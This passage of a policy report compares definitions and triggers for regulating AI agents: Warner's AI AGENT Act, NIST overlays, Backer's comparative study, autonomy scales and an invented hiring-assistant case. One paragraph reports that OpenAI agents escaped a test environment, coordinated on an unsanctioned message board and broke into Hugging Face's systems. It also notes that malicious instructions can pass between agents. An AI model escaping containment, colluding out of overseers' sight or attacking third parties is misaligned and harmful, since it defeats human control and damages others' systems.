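Anyone who offers such an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the agent uses a platform's special interface for agents. Registered agents must protect users' data, not use it for advertising, follow users' instructions, keep records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users cannot waive these duties. The draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so someone who sends OpenClaw to a large shop through this interface would have to register too.

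An agent can lose access because of later conduct. The FTC can remove a provider from the register for breaking the duties, and a platform can shut out an agent that repeatedly helps with fraud. The agent's role also matters, because the FTC may write special terms for settings where privacy, money or safety is at stake. The FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a fine could grow quickly.

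Most rules for agents only impose burdens, so developers want their products to fall outside them. This bill also gives registered agents a right of access, which is what Perplexity wanted from Amazon. A developer that wants such access has a reason to call its product a custodial user agent and accept the duties.

A developer loses this reason to register if it can reach the shop another way. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's assistant does. A developer that already reaches the shop through the browser might prefer to stay unregistered and keep using customers' data for advertising. Because the definition includes only agents that act transparently, the duties might not apply at all to an agent that hides what it is.

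The duties also protect only the user. Suppose an employer authorises the hiring assistant to manage its account on a job site with 60 million American members. If the bill covers business accounts, the assistant must not cause foreseeable harm to the employer, but it has no similar duty to an applicant it scores unfairly.

When Warner presented the bill, he cited a recent break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The company announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an investigation by METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. The definition in the June draft would not have covered these agents,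 because no consumer had authorised them to visit a platform.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) also announces the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to test the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment. Warner thus bases the trigger on a model's capability in this bill and on authority and access in another.

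Neither kind of trigger determines who pays for an agent's mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than she expected. The AI AGENT Act doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss.

According to the official record, U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. The bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before ending on 3 January 2027.

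### One agent or several

NIST takes a narrower approach because it is concerned with security. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts the agency's existing catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and logging, to a particular kind of technology. NIST planned one overlay for organisations that use a single agent and another for those that use several together.

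The trigger is architectural because it depends on how many agents the system has. NIST does not need an exact definition of an agent for this purpose. In January 2026, its AI centre asked the public for advice on securing agents, which it described broadly as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

Osmond and Jego's complaint that the number of agents is the wrong thing to look at has less force here, for two reasons. Several agents together raise security problems that one agent does not, because a malicious instruction can pass from one to another in a message. An organisation with a single agent also still gets a set of controls.

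Osmond and Jego also criticise NIST's older, more general framework for managing AI risk because it relies heavily on testing. They say testing can check a fixed output against a known answer but cannot validate an agent that takes a new path each time. Security controls partly avoid this problem. For example, an agent without permission to delete records will be blocked whichever path leads it to try.

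Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's controls, although customers may require them in contracts. American federal agencies must apply the underlying catalogue to their own systems, so a final overlay would probably influence those agencies and government suppliers most.

### The same words, different rules

| Instrument | How it describes an agent | What decides the treatment | What follows | Is it binding? |
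|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Opinions | Autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution | Sector and potential impact, and the type of decision | Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors, self-assessment elsewhere | A policy document that later rules must put into effect |
| Singapore's framework | Plans and carries out sequences of actions for users' goals | Field, access, reversibility and autonomy, as the organisation judges them | Suggested limits, approvals and monitoring | No |
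| Warner's bill | Software that a user has authorised to act on a large platform | The user's authority, the platform's size and the agent's conduct | Access for the agent, registration and duties of care | Not unless Congress passes it |
| NIST's draft controls | Plans and takes autonomous actions that affect real-world systems | Whether one agent or several work together | A set of security controls | Not for private companies |

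The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer found a similar pattern in a larger group of instruments. His paper compares thirteen issued between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to its abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), though the abstract names fifteen besides China's. Those fifteen include the EU's AI Act, a Japanese law, American presidential orders, the African Union's AI strategy, and advice from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Backer classes only the EU and Japanese texts as binding legislation.

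Backer argues that these texts share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, but that their rules differ sharply because governments want different things. In his reading, the EU wants to protect fundamental rights, Singapore the integrity of markets, the Five Eyes cybersecurity, and Canada the accountability of officials, while China wants modernisation directed by the party and the state.

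The four instruments in the table mostly support Backer's claim of sharp divergence. On "human oversight", China gives the user a right of final decision, Singapore makes a recommendation, and Warner's bill provides a right to withdraw an agent's authority. But Backer also suggests that governments exaggerate their differences and that the operative texts may diverge less than the rhetoric. Both claims could be true if the texts recommend similar safeguards but give different people the power to decide when they apply. For example, China and Singapore both tell organisations to limit what agents may do alone, but only China reserves decisions about permitted uses in sensitive sectors for the authorities.

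Backer adds that none of the instruments deals adequately with agents that themselves carry out government functions. One example would be an agent that helps a ministry decide which other agents may operate.

### Grading agents on several scales

All these instruments use more than one feature of an agent, but none gives a formula for combining those features. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a profile with four scales. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with changes to the physical world counting for more than changes in a simulation. Goal complexity is how well the agent can break a difficult goal into smaller ones and pursue them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

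The profile distinguishes agents that a single scale would group together. A program that plays Go may choose every move itself, which makes it highly autonomous, but it has low efficacy because it affects nothing outside the game, and low generality because it can do only one thing. A general office assistant that asks before every step may have low autonomy but high efficacy and generality. Rule writers could then require approval steps for agents with both high autonomy and high efficacy, and wider testing for agents with high generality.

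*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only one feature, autonomy, and defines each level by the user's role. The hiring assistant could work at any of its five levels.

| Level | The user's part | What it could mean for the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The recruiter runs the process and asks for help with single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the shortlist, and the recruiter can take over any step |
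| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads and asks the recruiter about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only before risky steps, such as rejections, or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The recruiter can read the log and switch the assistant off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable model can run at autonomy level 1 and a weak one at level 5. They suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level an agent may run at, given its abilities and surroundings.

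An inspector can check much of this in the wrapper by looking at when the software stops for user input. It is harder to check what the user does at that point. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it is acting as an observer, even if the system was designed to make them an approver.

A single assistant may also run at several levels at once, for example level 5 for scheduling interviews and level 2 for choosing the shortlist. China's three classes of decision avoid this problem because they grade decisions rather than agents, but somebody has to classify every type of decision an agent can make.

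Osmond and Jego, who reject levels of autonomy altogether, also worry that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for the top two levels of a five-level scale, agents at level 3 will get a safe harbour even though many already have the loop and the tools. This is an argument against setting the threshold too high, but it would not apply to a rule with some duties at every level.

A profile with four scales will also be harder to apply and to challenge than a single threshold. Suppose two inspectors each score an agent and agree 80 percent of the time on any one scale. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four scores only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A developer that learns its model is above 10^25 FLOP can recount the operations, but if it learns its agent scored 4 out of 5 for goal complexity, it can only argue about what a 4 means. An applicant who thinks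 the agent should have scored higher will find the score even harder to challenge, because she cannot see how the agent works.

Legislators could add the scores together, but the total hides the differences the profile was meant to show. An agent with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total as one with 2 on every scale. They could instead set a minimum for two scales, such as 3 for both autonomy and efficacy. This is easier to apply, but the rule would not cover an agent with 5 for autonomy and 2 for efficacy.

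Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could fairly reply that a single line is easy to apply partly because it ignores most of what matters, as the compute threshold did with o1-mini. The objection is serious where a score can lead to a fine, but much less so in guidance like Singapore's, where an organisation uses the scores to think about its own agent and doesn't have to prove them to anyone.

### One hiring assistant, five changes

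The following example is invented for illustration and applies five simple rules to one product. A small company builds a writing tool for personnel departments on a rented language model and gradually turns it into a full hiring assistant. Each rule uses a different trigger:

- The architecture rule covers software that repeatedly runs a model's output as commands and returns the results to the model.
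- The role rule covers tools intended to rank, filter or select applicants.
- The behaviour rule pauses any agent that has sent 50 emails to applicants without a person's approval.
- The access rule covers agents that read untrusted input, hold private data and can communicate with outsiders.
- The developer rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Change | Architecture | Role | Behaviour | Access | Developer |
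|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It drafts job adverts | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| It gains a loop with email and calendar tools | Responds | Misses it | Responds, by starting to count | Responds | Misses it |
| It ranks applicants | Misses it, since nothing in the design changes | Responds | Misses it, since ranking sends no email | Misses it if the CVs already arrived by email | Misses it |
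| The company renames it a "search aid" | Still applies | May stop applying if the regulator trusts the name | Still applies | Still applies | Never applied |
| The employer copies it into a team of agents | Misses the change unless the rule counts agents | Still applies | Misses the total if each copy has its own count | Misses it if each agent has only some of the three properties | Misses it |

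Giving the assistant its tools triggers three rules, but only the role rule is triggered when the assistant begins to rank people. That change probably matters most to applicants. The role rule is also the only one that someone might evade by using a new name.

The developer rule never applies because the company is small. If one of the largest AI companies had built the same product, the rule would have applied from the start, when the tool only wrote adverts. That would fit the rule's purpose, which is to supervise the company, but it would do little for the applicants.

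The move to a team is the hardest change to detect. If one agent reads CVs, a second looks up personnel files and a third sends the emails, only the team as a whole has all three properties in the access rule. An earlier test of the assistant's conduct might also be out of date, since Vaid's agents behaved differently in teams. The role rule works best here, provided the regulator treats linked agents as one system, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do.

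A legislature could join the role and access rules with "and" or "or". If it used "and", the combined rule would first apply when the assistant began to rank applicants, and calling the assistant a "search aid" could then exempt it. If it used "or", the rule would apply as soon as the assistant had its email tools, and renaming the assistant would not exempt it because its access would be the same. But the "or" version would also cover almost every assistant that manages someone's inbox.

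The legislature could reduce this drawback by attaching different duties to each trigger, much as China has lighter rules for office work than for sensitive sectors. The company might have to log the agent's emails because of its access alone, and also test it for bias if it ranks applicants. If the company then renamed the assistant a "search aid" and stopped testing it, it would still have to keep the log, and an inspector who read the log would see that the assistant was sending rejections.
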